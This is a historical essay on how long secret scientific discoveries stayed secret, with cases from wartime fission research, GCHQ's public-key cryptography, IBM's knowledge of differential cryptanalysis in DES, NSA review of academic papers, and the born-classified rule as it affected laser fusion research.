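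One German scientist, Paul Harteck, could probably have used Fermi's withheld measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. Harteck was a Hamburg chemist who had written to the War Office about explosives in 1939. In the spring of 1940 he borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide from industry to try as a moderator. He asked for all the uranium available but received only 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. Popp and de Klerk think the Army settled on heavy water soon afterwards, though no surviving document records the decision. Harteck later said he never believed the people who told him carbon would not work. The *Physical Review* was still reaching Berlin that summer, and a value published there would have given him evidence to argue with months before Bothe's experiment.

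This is the best case left for Weart's claim, and it is modest. Harteck might have got more uranium and shown that neutrons multiply, and his colleague Karl Wirtz later thought this would have changed the project's course. A bomb would also have needed a government willing to pay for it. The German project employed fewer than a hundred people and spent about a thousandth of what the Americans did. Popp and de Klerk do not rule out that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs before the end of the war, but only if a much larger effort had started early. We can use modern simulations to establish how strongly Bothe's graphite absorbed neutrons, but not whether one more American paper would have persuaded the German army to pay for such an effort.

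If the number mattered as much as Weart thought, hiding it would have misled an ally as well as the enemy, a drawback he does not discuss. By his own account, the French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

### Turner's idea, seven weeks later

Bothe needed a large quantity of graphite to check Heisenberg's guess, but a theorist could arrive at Turner's idea using only published research. Turner had predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which offered a way to avoid the hardest part of making a uranium bomb, separating the two isotopes of uranium. The isotopes are chemically identical, so separating them takes an enormous industrial effort, whereas chemists can separate plutonium from uranium by ordinary means.

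Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a young theorist who worked closely with Heisenberg, reached nearly the same conclusion in a secret report dated 17 July 1940, *Die Möglichkeit der Energiegewinnung aus 238 U* ("The possibility of obtaining energy from uranium-238") (Weizsäcker, 1940). This was about seven weeks after Turner sent his paper to Szilard. Schäfer reports that Weizsäcker clearly identified the new element as a possible explosive and that the report went to the Army Ordnance Office.

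Von Weizsäcker did not need Turner's paper. According to Popp and de Klerk, he reasoned from Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler's theory of fission, which can be used to judge which heavy nuclei will split easily. *Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* notes that they published it in the *Physical Review* on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. By the time Turner agreed to withhold his paper, the theory behind it had been in print for almost nine months.

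Uranium has 92 protons in its nucleus, and von Weizsäcker wrongly expected the useful product to be element 93, which soon decays into element 94, plutonium. McMillan and Abelson's letter from Berkeley, published in June despite Szilard's campaign, contained what he needed to correct this. It appeared in the same American journal as the paper that had given him the idea. Popp and de Klerk say the letter reached Berlin by July or August, but his error suggests that he had not yet seen or absorbed it when he wrote his report.

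Withholding Turner's paper therefore caused a delay of a few weeks at most. Schäfer calls the plutonium route a classic example of what Merton termed a multiple discovery, one that different researchers make independently. He compares von Weizsäcker's report with a memorandum that Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote in May 1941, and quotes a historian's remark that each was practically a translation of the other. Both men foresaw small reactors and a new explosive.

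In a 1991 interview quoted by Schäfer, von Weizsäcker recalled that he had considered keeping the idea to himself instead of writing a report. He said he wrote it because he hoped to become a man whom Hitler would have to consult. He was almost eighty at the time of the interview and had spent decades defending his wartime conduct, so his account of his motives may be unreliable. If it is accurate, though, Turner's secret briefly depended on whether von Weizsäcker, who was 28 and had never heard of it, chose to write his report.

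Germany did almost nothing with the idea. Studying element 94 required a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and Bothe's in Heidelberg did not run until autumn 1944. The Army's technical review of February 1942 covered the element only in an annex. Making it in quantity also required a working reactor, which Germany never had. So the early loss of Turner's secret did little damage because Germany lacked a reactor, the one thing Fermi's number might conceivably have helped with.

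### What Flerov noticed in the journals

Soviet physicists knew about chain reactions without being told by the Americans. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. That year Flerov, his superior Igor Kurchatov and two colleagues sent the Soviet Academy of Sciences a research plan on using fission in a chain reaction, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. In February 1941 V.A. Maslov, a physicist in Ukraine, wrote to the defence commissar that recent papers, most of them published abroad, pointed to a possible chain reaction in uranium-235 (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

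Soviet physicists could not persuade anyone that the matter was urgent. The authorities asked the Radium Institute about proposals from Maslov and his colleagues, and an assessor there (1941) replied that practical use was "a more or less distant prospect". Germany invaded two months later. Physicists joined the army, research centres moved east, and work on fission stopped.

According to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flerov, by then a junior officer, came across recent foreign scientific journals in 1942 and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from them. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had classified the research. He wrote to Kurchatov, got no reply, and then wrote to Stalin to urge that research resume.

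Flerov may have had a more personal reason to notice. He and Petrzhak had published their discovery in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the bookseller Ptak writes in a blog post that it passed without comment. Ptak attributes this to American caution about revealing a bomb project, which seems doubtful because there was no bomb project of any size in 1940, and physicists often ignore good papers for ordinary reasons. But an author who expected a response and got none would probably keep looking for one.

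How much an observer can infer from silence in the journals depends on how likely that silence would be without a secret project. By Bayes's rule, noticing the silence multiplies the odds that a project exists by the probability of silence if there is one, divided by the probability of silence if there is none. Suppose, with invented figures, that Flerov initially gave an American bomb project a 10 per cent chance, and that such a project would certainly stop nuclear papers from appearing. If wartime disruption alone had a 20 per cent chance of producing the same silence, his estimate should rise to 36 per cent. Disruption would be much less likely to stop nuclear papers while other physics papers kept appearing. If the chance of that were 2 per cent, his estimate should rise to 85 per cent.

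Withholding a few papers need not attract attention, because the field's other papers hide the gap. The American silence on fission became conspicuous because most physicists had gone into war work. To hide it, the United States would have needed physicists to keep publishing ordinary fission papers when it wanted those same people to work on the bomb.

The effect of Flerov's letter is much less certain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Spies had meanwhile given the Soviet government far better evidence than missing articles. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* attributes the renewal of fission research to intelligence about German, British and American work. An archive's summary of a wartime letter by Kurchatov says that both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports had prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late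 1942 or early 1943. The programme was not a priority at first. Stalin gave the bomb top national priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today (1996).

The letter is therefore good evidence that an expert can detect a secret project from missing publications. It is weak evidence that the silence led to the Soviet bomb, because the spies would still have reported if Flerov had never opened those journals. He already believed that a chain reaction was possible. The missing articles gave him something that was not in Fermi's or Turner's papers, a reason to think that well-funded foreigners believed it too.

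A competent rival arrived at Turner's idea after seven weeks. After about two years, Flerov worked out that serious American work existed, without access to intelligence. Fermi's value lasted longest as a secret, in that no German measurement during the war came close to it. That is what one might expect, because a rival could not calculate it from published theory and had to repeat a difficult experiment on impure material. But Heisenberg had already guessed the number, and Germany would still have needed purer graphite to take full advantage of it.

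## How long did secret discoveries in cryptography stay secret?

It is hard to tell how long the physicists' secrets would have lasted without the war, because many of the people who might have rediscovered them had stopped publishing or joined the army. Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, has two peacetime cases in which we can date both the secret discovery and the public one. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a new way to encrypt messages, and American academics found it a few years later. At about the same time, a team at IBM was using a powerful method of attacking ciphers that nobody published until 1990.

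### Encryption without a shared secret

A cipher scrambles a message with a *key*, usually a long number. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient needed the same secret key, so someone had to deliver it in advance. James Ellis, who worked on protecting British communications at GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces struggled to manage these keys in the 1960s. Like everyone else, he assumed that a shared secret key was unavoidable, because without one an eavesdropper would know everything the recipient knew and could read the same messages.

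Ellis changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure speech. In its scheme, the listener adds random noise to the telephone line and subtracts it at his own end, while an eavesdropper hears only the noise. Ellis saw that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. In bed one night he asked himself whether ordinary ciphers could do the same, and within minutes he proved that they could in principle.

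Ellis set out the idea of non-secret encryption in a secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, but he did not know how to build a usable system. His proof uses three enormous tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result. The sender looks up that result and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient then looks up that entry and the random number in the third table to find the message. An eavesdropper would have to search for the random number, which has 2^100 possibilities in the example given in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008).

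No one at GCHQ solved the problem for almost four years. Then Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had joined about six weeks earlier, heard about it from his mentor and solved it the same evening. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried.

*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a method in which the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends out the product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. If the primes are 5 and 7, *N* is 35. To send the number 2, the sender divides 2^35 by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient then divides 18^5 by 7 and 18^3 by 5, and gets a remainder of 2 each time. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 2. Choosing the powers 5 and 3 requires knowing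 both primes, which are easy to find from 35, but nobody had a fast way to find two very large primes from their product.

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks's who had also joined GCHQ, tried to find a flaw in this and came up with another method instead. In the simpler version he devised in the autumn of 1974, two people agree openly on a number *x*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x^a*, and the other picks *b* and sends *x^b*, keeping only remainders as before. Each then raises what they received to their own secret power. Both arrive at *x^ab*, which they can use as a key. Williamson did not write this up until August 1976. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) explained that he had delayed partly because he had no proof that such methods were secure and had "come to doubt the whole theory".

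By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had presented the general idea at a conference. In November 1976 they published the same method of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT issued the method now called RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of it. The field became known as *public-key cryptography*.

| Idea | Secret date | Public date | Lag |
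|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | about 2 years |

The dates are slightly uncertain. Cocks puts Diffie and Hellman's first paper in January 1976, which would shorten the longest lag to six years. The dates of the secret discoveries come from GCHQ's own papers, released two decades later, but *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

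GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's idea to a working method, while academics took about ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's conference paper to RSA. The difference may be luck, since Cocks needed only an evening once he knew about the problem. But a published problem can reach anyone with the right background, whereas GCHQ had to wait until it happened to hire a number theorist.

### What GCHQ did with its lead

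GCHQ never used its methods while it alone had them. Its engineers preferred Williamson's method to Cocks's, but they worried about authentication, or how each side could be sure who was at the other end. Computers were also too slow then. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key. Cocks told Chalkdust that GCHQ considered the idea very seriously and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Ellis had been trying to make key distribution cheaper, and paying for special hardware would have defeated that purpose.

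Cocks dates the first commercial products to about 1985. Outsiders had known about RSA for eight years by then, so GCHQ lost its lead well before the technology was ready to make use of the discovery.

The managers also decided against a patent, because they would have had to publish the method to get one. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) reports that when Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted to go public and block it, but his superiors overruled him.

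After 1977, the only thing left to hide was that GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography first. Diffie heard a rumour of this and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did". Managers considered an announcement in 1984 but dropped the plan because of the row over *Spycatcher*, Bostrom's example of suppression backfiring. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, and GCHQ filed it away until December 1997, releasing it shortly after he died. In its introduction, quoted in Gutmann's *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), GCHQ explained that Cocks was about to speak at a public conference and that this was a good opportunity to set the record straight. Ellis's original reports of 1970 stayed secret until 2016, when GCHQ's director published them to accompany a speech at MIT (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public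 key cryptography*).

Ellis defended the general practice of secrecy. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible, so cryptographers reveal their secrets only when "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". It's hard to see what benefit secrecy still had in this case after 1977, except perhaps that it kept rivals from judging how good GCHQ's mathematicians were.

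Public-key cryptography is a doubtful example of a dangerous finding. An agency that intercepts messages may well consider better encryption for everyone harmful, but the same methods protect online banking and shopping. Singh thinks GCHQ might never have revealed its work if the academics had not rediscovered it. Their rediscovery was therefore fortunate for almost everyone outside the agency.

### A public cipher with a secret reason

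IBM's secret better fits the definition of a dangerous finding, because it was a way of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the data sent by its cash machines. The cipher IBM developed became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977 for the government's unclassified data.

The bureau published DES in full. The cipher splits a message into 64-bit blocks and scrambles each block in sixteen rounds. Every round uses eight tables called *S-boxes*, each of which replaces six bits with four. Anyone could read the tables, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen their entries.

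IBM had chosen the tables in DES largely to defeat an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. In a weak cipher, some differences turn up far more often than they would by chance, and these give clues to the key. IBM's designers knew the method by 1974, and the tables they chose left very few such clues. DES therefore protected all its users against the attack, even those who had never heard of it.

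Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, eventually explained the silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that IBM discussed the matter with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and they concluded that publishing the design criteria would reveal the attack. Since the attack worked against many ciphers, revealing it would weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. Coppersmith also mentions a concern that publication could harm national security.

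The NSA's part in this was partly public at the time. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) records IBM's explanation that the NSA's tests of the cipher had produced sensitive information, which the agency asked IBM not to discuss. In 1976, a designer had told a workshop that IBM developed its criteria independently, but that they matched some that were already classified. If those included the defences against differential cryptanalysis, the NSA knew about the attack before IBM did, and the secret dates from before 1974.

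Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988. The next year, Shamir demonstrated the attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining the method. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on another cipher, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. IBM's discovery therefore stayed secret for about sixteen years if the secret ended with publication, or fourteen if it ended when outsiders first worked on the idea. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) gives a figure of eighteen years, measured to when Coppersmith admitted what IBM had known, shortly before the book went to press.

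### What the silence cost

People who see an unexplained choice in a cipher may suspect a *trapdoor*, a hidden weakness that lets the designers read everything encrypted with it. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), written by staff of the National Bureau of Standards, describes a workshop held there in September 1976. The designer of a cipher discussed at the workshop confirmed that its S-boxes, or substitution tables, were not random and said that random ones would have been less secure. One participant had found no weakness in them but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor. Others questioned whether a public standard should rest on classified criteria.

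Most of the participants accepted the designer's word, but the allegations continued. The Senate committee began an investigation in late 1977 and concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design. But it also found that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. In 1994, Coppersmith was still trying to dispel the idea of a trapdoor. He wrote that the reason for the silence was "the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses".

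He was right about the strengths. Biham and Shamir found that DES with random S-boxes is very easy to break, and that changing even one S-box entry can weaken DES. Their attack on the real DES requires the target's own machine to encrypt about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. The designers could have settled the argument in 1976 if they had been free to explain their choices.

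People who designed other ciphers without knowing about the attack fared worse. FEAL, a Japanese cipher whose proponents described it as better than DES in several respects, could be broken in its eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages. Ralph Merkle had independently worked on the problem that public-key cryptography solved, but the sixteen-round version of his cipher Khafre could be broken in about an hour on a personal computer. Another designer rearranged DES to make it faster and claimed that the result was no less secure, but Biham and Shamir broke it in less than 0.2 seconds. Because DES was public, people borrowed from it, but they could not tell which features they needed to keep.

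It is unclear how much practical harm this did. Until the late 1980s, only those who knew of the attack could exploit these weaknesses, mainly the NSA, IBM and any other agency that had discovered it independently. The harm to users of weak ciphers was therefore largely the same thing as the American advantage that Coppersmith describes. How much intelligence the NSA gained from the attack is not public.

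IBM built a defence into DES before anyone outside knew of the attack, so users were protected while it stayed secret. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, describes a less fortunate case in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011). Around 1990 he found a way to corrupt the records that computers use to find one another on the internet. He showed his paper only to trusted colleagues and an emergency response team. The attack eventually appeared anyway, through a leak, a theft or rediscovery. He concluded that his silence had mainly delayed the countermeasures.

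The designers' secret knowledge was also incomplete. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui developed *linear cryptanalysis*, which exploits places where a cipher behaves almost like a simple sum of its inputs. It needs about a tenth as much text as Biham and Shamir's attack and doesn't require the attacker to choose the messages. IBM had required that no single output bit of an S-box come close to such a sum. Coppersmith wrote that extending the rule to combinations of output bits would have made DES more resistant, but that as far as he could remember the team had not done so. Open discussion of the criteria in 1976 might have exposed the gap. But the attack was harder to carry out than trying every key, so DES lost little in practice. The NSA may also have known about linear cryptanalysis and not told IBM. Coppersmith refused to answer when Biham and Shamir asked whether their attack was the strongest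 his team had known.

### Why did one secret last so much longer?

Cocks's method stayed secret for a little over three years and differential cryptanalysis for about sixteen. Some of that difference may be chance. Suppose both secrets faced the same constant yearly risk of rediscovery, as in the simple model earlier. The probability that either secret would last at least *R* times as long as the other is then 2/(1 + *R*). Here *R* is about 4.7, so a gap this wide would occur in roughly 35 per cent of such pairs. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but the people involved left enough evidence to suggest some reasons for the difference.

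The size of the open field does not explain how long each discovery stayed secret. In 1974 very few academics worked on cryptography, and there was little for them to read. Two New York Times articles collected in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) describe Diffie driving around the country to talk to anyone who knew about the subject, and report that Hellman's colleagues thought it was "born classified", like the atomic bomb. Yet this tiny field found all three of GCHQ's ideas within seven years. By the 1980s there was an extensive literature on attacking DES, but differential cryptanalysis remained secret.

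The number of people working on the particular problem mattered more. Diffie, Hellman and Merkle all wanted strangers to be able to communicate securely, and anyone planning to encrypt messages across a large network would face the same problem. Diffie heard from a Berkeley student that Merkle was trying to solve it. He persuaded the student that it couldn't be done, then went back to thinking about it himself. None of the three needed a hint from GCHQ, so hiding even the existence of its methods did not keep them secret for long.

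Outsiders had plenty of hints about DES. They knew that IBM was hiding something about the S-boxes and that part of it was classified. In 1976 a group that included Hellman, Merkle and Diffie worked out several of the design rules from the S-box tables, but they could not tell from the rules which attack IBM was guarding against. The hints were also ambiguous, since a deliberate structure could be either a defence or a trapdoor, and people who suspected a trapdoor had reason to look for one instead of for the attack.

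The strength of DES probably also helped to keep differential cryptanalysis secret. Researchers spent years looking for shortcuts against the one public cipher that IBM had specifically hardened against this attack, so the method would have shown them very little if they had tried it. The attack was easier for outsiders to discover on FEAL, whose designers had not known to defend against it. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke FEAL's four-round version with a technique that already contained some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis, and Biham and Shamir say that FEAL prompted the first version of their own attack.

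## What does official secrecy over single ideas do to the research around them?

GCHQ and IBM hid work by their own staff, but a government has much less control over an outsider's idea. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he could disclose the principles of his device only to federal agents. If he told anyone else, he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

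The office was using the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A patent application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so publishing it can help an enemy as well as a competitor. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must withhold both the application and the patent (Federal Register, 2025). The secrecy order also forbids the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention to reveal anything about it, according to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. On paper this is highly selective secrecy, since each order covers a single invention.

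Davida's letter gave no reason for the order, no end date and no sign that he could appeal, although the Act allowed appeals. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a second case from the same months. Three Seattle engineers, including Carl Nicolai, received an order after applying for a patent on an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both sets of inventors found supporters, and newspapers reported the protests so widely that far more people heard of the two devices than would ever have read the patents. The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, about two months after imposing it, and the engineers' order in October.

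### Pressure on academic cryptographers

Cryptographers had already received one warning in 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was planning a symposium on new encryption methods. He said that presenting the papers might expose the authors and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers some cryptography as a munition. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address in the letter.

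The society went ahead with the presentations, and the government did nothing. Some graduate students let their faculty advisers present their papers so that the universities would back them legally. Admiral Bobby Inman, then director of the NSA, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Inman may well have been right, but the students could not have known that when they decided who should speak.

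The NSA also had some influence over research funding. In May 1977 two of its representatives visited the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, and a programme officer there agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment. The Foundation kept the right to fund what it liked and said it would disregard unexplained objections. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the Foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. The NSA thought that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men talk to it about funding instead.

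The Foundation funded both. Adleman's grant came in December 1980 with a new condition. If he produced anything that might need classifying, he had to show it to the Foundation before publishing and wait up to sixty days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment. After negotiations, Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. Ordinary paperwork would have taken some of that time, so secrecy probably caused only part of the delay.

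The NSA had serious reasons for concern. Wallerstein lists three: foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, or learn something that helped them read American messages. Cipher equipment also stays in use for a long time, and a published discovery could shorten the life of all of it. In 1982 the NSA was working on equipment meant to last through 2030, and some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War.

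But secrecy would have had to last for decades to protect such machines, and outsiders found all three of GCHQ's ideas within seven years. Wallerstein also notes that companies increasingly needed encryption to protect their data against fraud and sabotage. Too much secrecy could therefore also harm national security.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

The NSA called for a dialogue with academics, and in 1980 the American Council on Education responded by forming the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members, Davida among them, included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

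The group first considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected this, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. The group instead proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask a committee of five for a ruling, but compliance would still be voluntary. The director of the NSA would choose two of the committee's members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three.

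Breit's committee also relied on cooperation in 1940, but its reviewers were physicists who could discuss a paper freely with one another. The NSA might not be able to tell an author what was wrong with a paper, because the explanation could itself be secret.

Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed control over research. His worry was reasonable in 1981, since he had already received a secrecy order that he could be imprisoned for violating.

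By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers, and the NSA had objected to two. Wallerstein says everyone was satisfied with how those two cases ended but doesn't say whether the authors cut anything, so at most two papers were changed. The field then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Because the scheme was at most two years old, the submissions equalled at least a fifth of the field's output in that time. The scheme clearly did little direct harm to the work of the authors who took part.

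It's less clear that the scheme protected anything. Researchers who volunteer a paper may be those who expect no trouble with it. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would escape review. To use invented figures, if researchers wrote 100 papers a year, half of them never reached the agency, and one paper in 500 was a blockbuster, then 500 papers would bypass review over ten years, with a 63 per cent chance that at least one was a blockbuster. The agency also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, because the referees had already read them by then.

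In *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Bellovin judges that the NSA's attempt to restrain civilian research failed to stop or even slow it. He adds that this failure helped the agency with its other job, protecting American communications. In the 1990s, criminals copied the identities of mobile phones, largely so that drug dealers could make and receive calls anonymously. Phone companies later ended this type of fraud with cryptographic authentication, which came out of that civilian research.

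Two later attempts to withhold single results also failed. In early 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a way of proving one's identity devised by the Israeli researchers Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. It used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inventors had already lectured on the work, and the office soon withdrew the order. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on two fast ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. Biham and Shamir soon broke a version of Khafre, so publication gave potential users a warning they would not have had without it.

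None of these episodes stopped academic cryptography from growing. The damage we can identify is a few months of delay, some anxious students and the time several inventors lost to secrecy orders. We can't count the people who chose another subject because cryptography seemed risky, but in a field of a few dozen researchers, losing even five or six would have mattered.

### Secret from the moment it exists

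American law goes much further for nuclear weapons. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found it difficult to draw a line between the two, so the Atomic Energy Act it passed in August 1946 controlled nearly everything in the field, as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*.

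The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to generate power. Normally a document becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down. Officials call this "born classified", and the government's only decision is whether to release the information.

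The rule also applies to information that the government never owned or paid for. A private physicist may lawfully work out a piece of Restricted Data but may not tell anyone who lacks permission to receive it. Quist points out that the physicist might not even be allowed to keep it.

Congress replaced the Act in 1954 because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Under the old law, officials could release information only if doing so would not adversely affect national security. The new law let them release whatever posed no "undue risk", an easier test to meet. But the definition of Restricted Data and the born-classified rule hardly changed.

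The government has seldom used the rule against private citizens. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and all four complied. This harmed research more than cutting a few sentences from an article, because it ended private work on the subject.

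Only one publisher, the political magazine *The Progressive*, has made the government go to court. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred it from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Since 1998 the energy secretary or the deputy secretary has had to decide personally whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

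### How secrecy divided fusion research

Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. In *inertial confinement fusion*, a laser or a beam of particles compresses a small capsule of fuel until it ignites. The method might one day produce electricity, but it also creates a very small thermonuclear explosion. It relies on the same basic physics as nuclear weapons, so the born-classified rule covered part of a civilian energy programme.

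Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist in San Diego who had once worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, returned from a Soviet-organised fusion conference in 1968 with ideas about using lasers. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on Alex Wellerstein's research, reports that the Atomic Energy Commission was not interested, and that Brueckner found support from the Defense Department and then from Kip Siegel, a physicist turned entrepreneur. In October 1969 Brueckner told the government that he thought he had worked out how to achieve laser fusion, and officials ordered him and Siegel to suspend their work at once.

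The officials thought Brueckner's idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb and suspected him of profiting from what he had learned as a government contractor. They also knew, as he did not, that John Nuckolls had been working secretly on a different approach to laser fusion since 1960 at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California. Brueckner reached the subject about nine years later. But knowledge "walks around with people", as Wellerstein puts it, and Brueckner's years at Los Alamos make it doubtful that this was an independent rediscovery.

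Brueckner and Siegel persisted. Officials threatened Brueckner with jail, and Siegel told newspapers that the government was silencing his company. In May 1972 the government let Nuckolls speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and that September he published an outline in *Nature*. Siegel's company, already burdened by the secrecy, then lost much of its advantage because anyone could now develop the technology.

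Wellerstein says that the lasers of the 1970s were too weak and that nobody had fully developed a way to focus them, so secrecy was not to blame for the company's failure to produce power.

The 1972 release left out much of the work on *indirect drive*, in which the laser or beam does not act on the fuel capsule itself, as it does in *direct drive*. That work stayed secret because of its link to weapons. By 1990, according to the National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program*, the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos concentrated on indirect drive, while the Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Rochester worked on direct drive. The council called Rochester an important link to research in other countries. Siegel's company survived as a supplier of fuel capsules.

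Livermore had the most powerful fusion laser in the world, by roughly a factor of ten, so outsiders could not see many of the best results. The council's committee wrote that classification limited the number and variety of people who could contribute to, criticise and evaluate the research, and thought this was already slowing both the military and the civilian work. It also recommended planning for a major upgrade of Livermore's laser, at a cost of up to $400 million. Most physicists could not judge the plans for the experiments that would justify the upgrade, because the committee could publish only unclassified excerpts from them.

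The committee called the connection between this kind of fusion and nuclear weapons "real and substantial", and it accepted classification as far as this was necessary to hinder the spread of weapons. But it complained that the rules went further than that. It asked the energy secretary to review them and to plan for the possibility that foreign scientists would publish material that was still secret in America.

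On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, announced an Openness Initiative that would "lift the veil of Cold War secrecy", in the words of a news release quoted by the National Academies. That month her department decided to declassify parts of the laser fusion programme. In its announcement, the department noted that researchers abroad were publishing work that in many cases duplicated earlier American results, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says that O'Leary released most of the inertial fusion research that had been secret.

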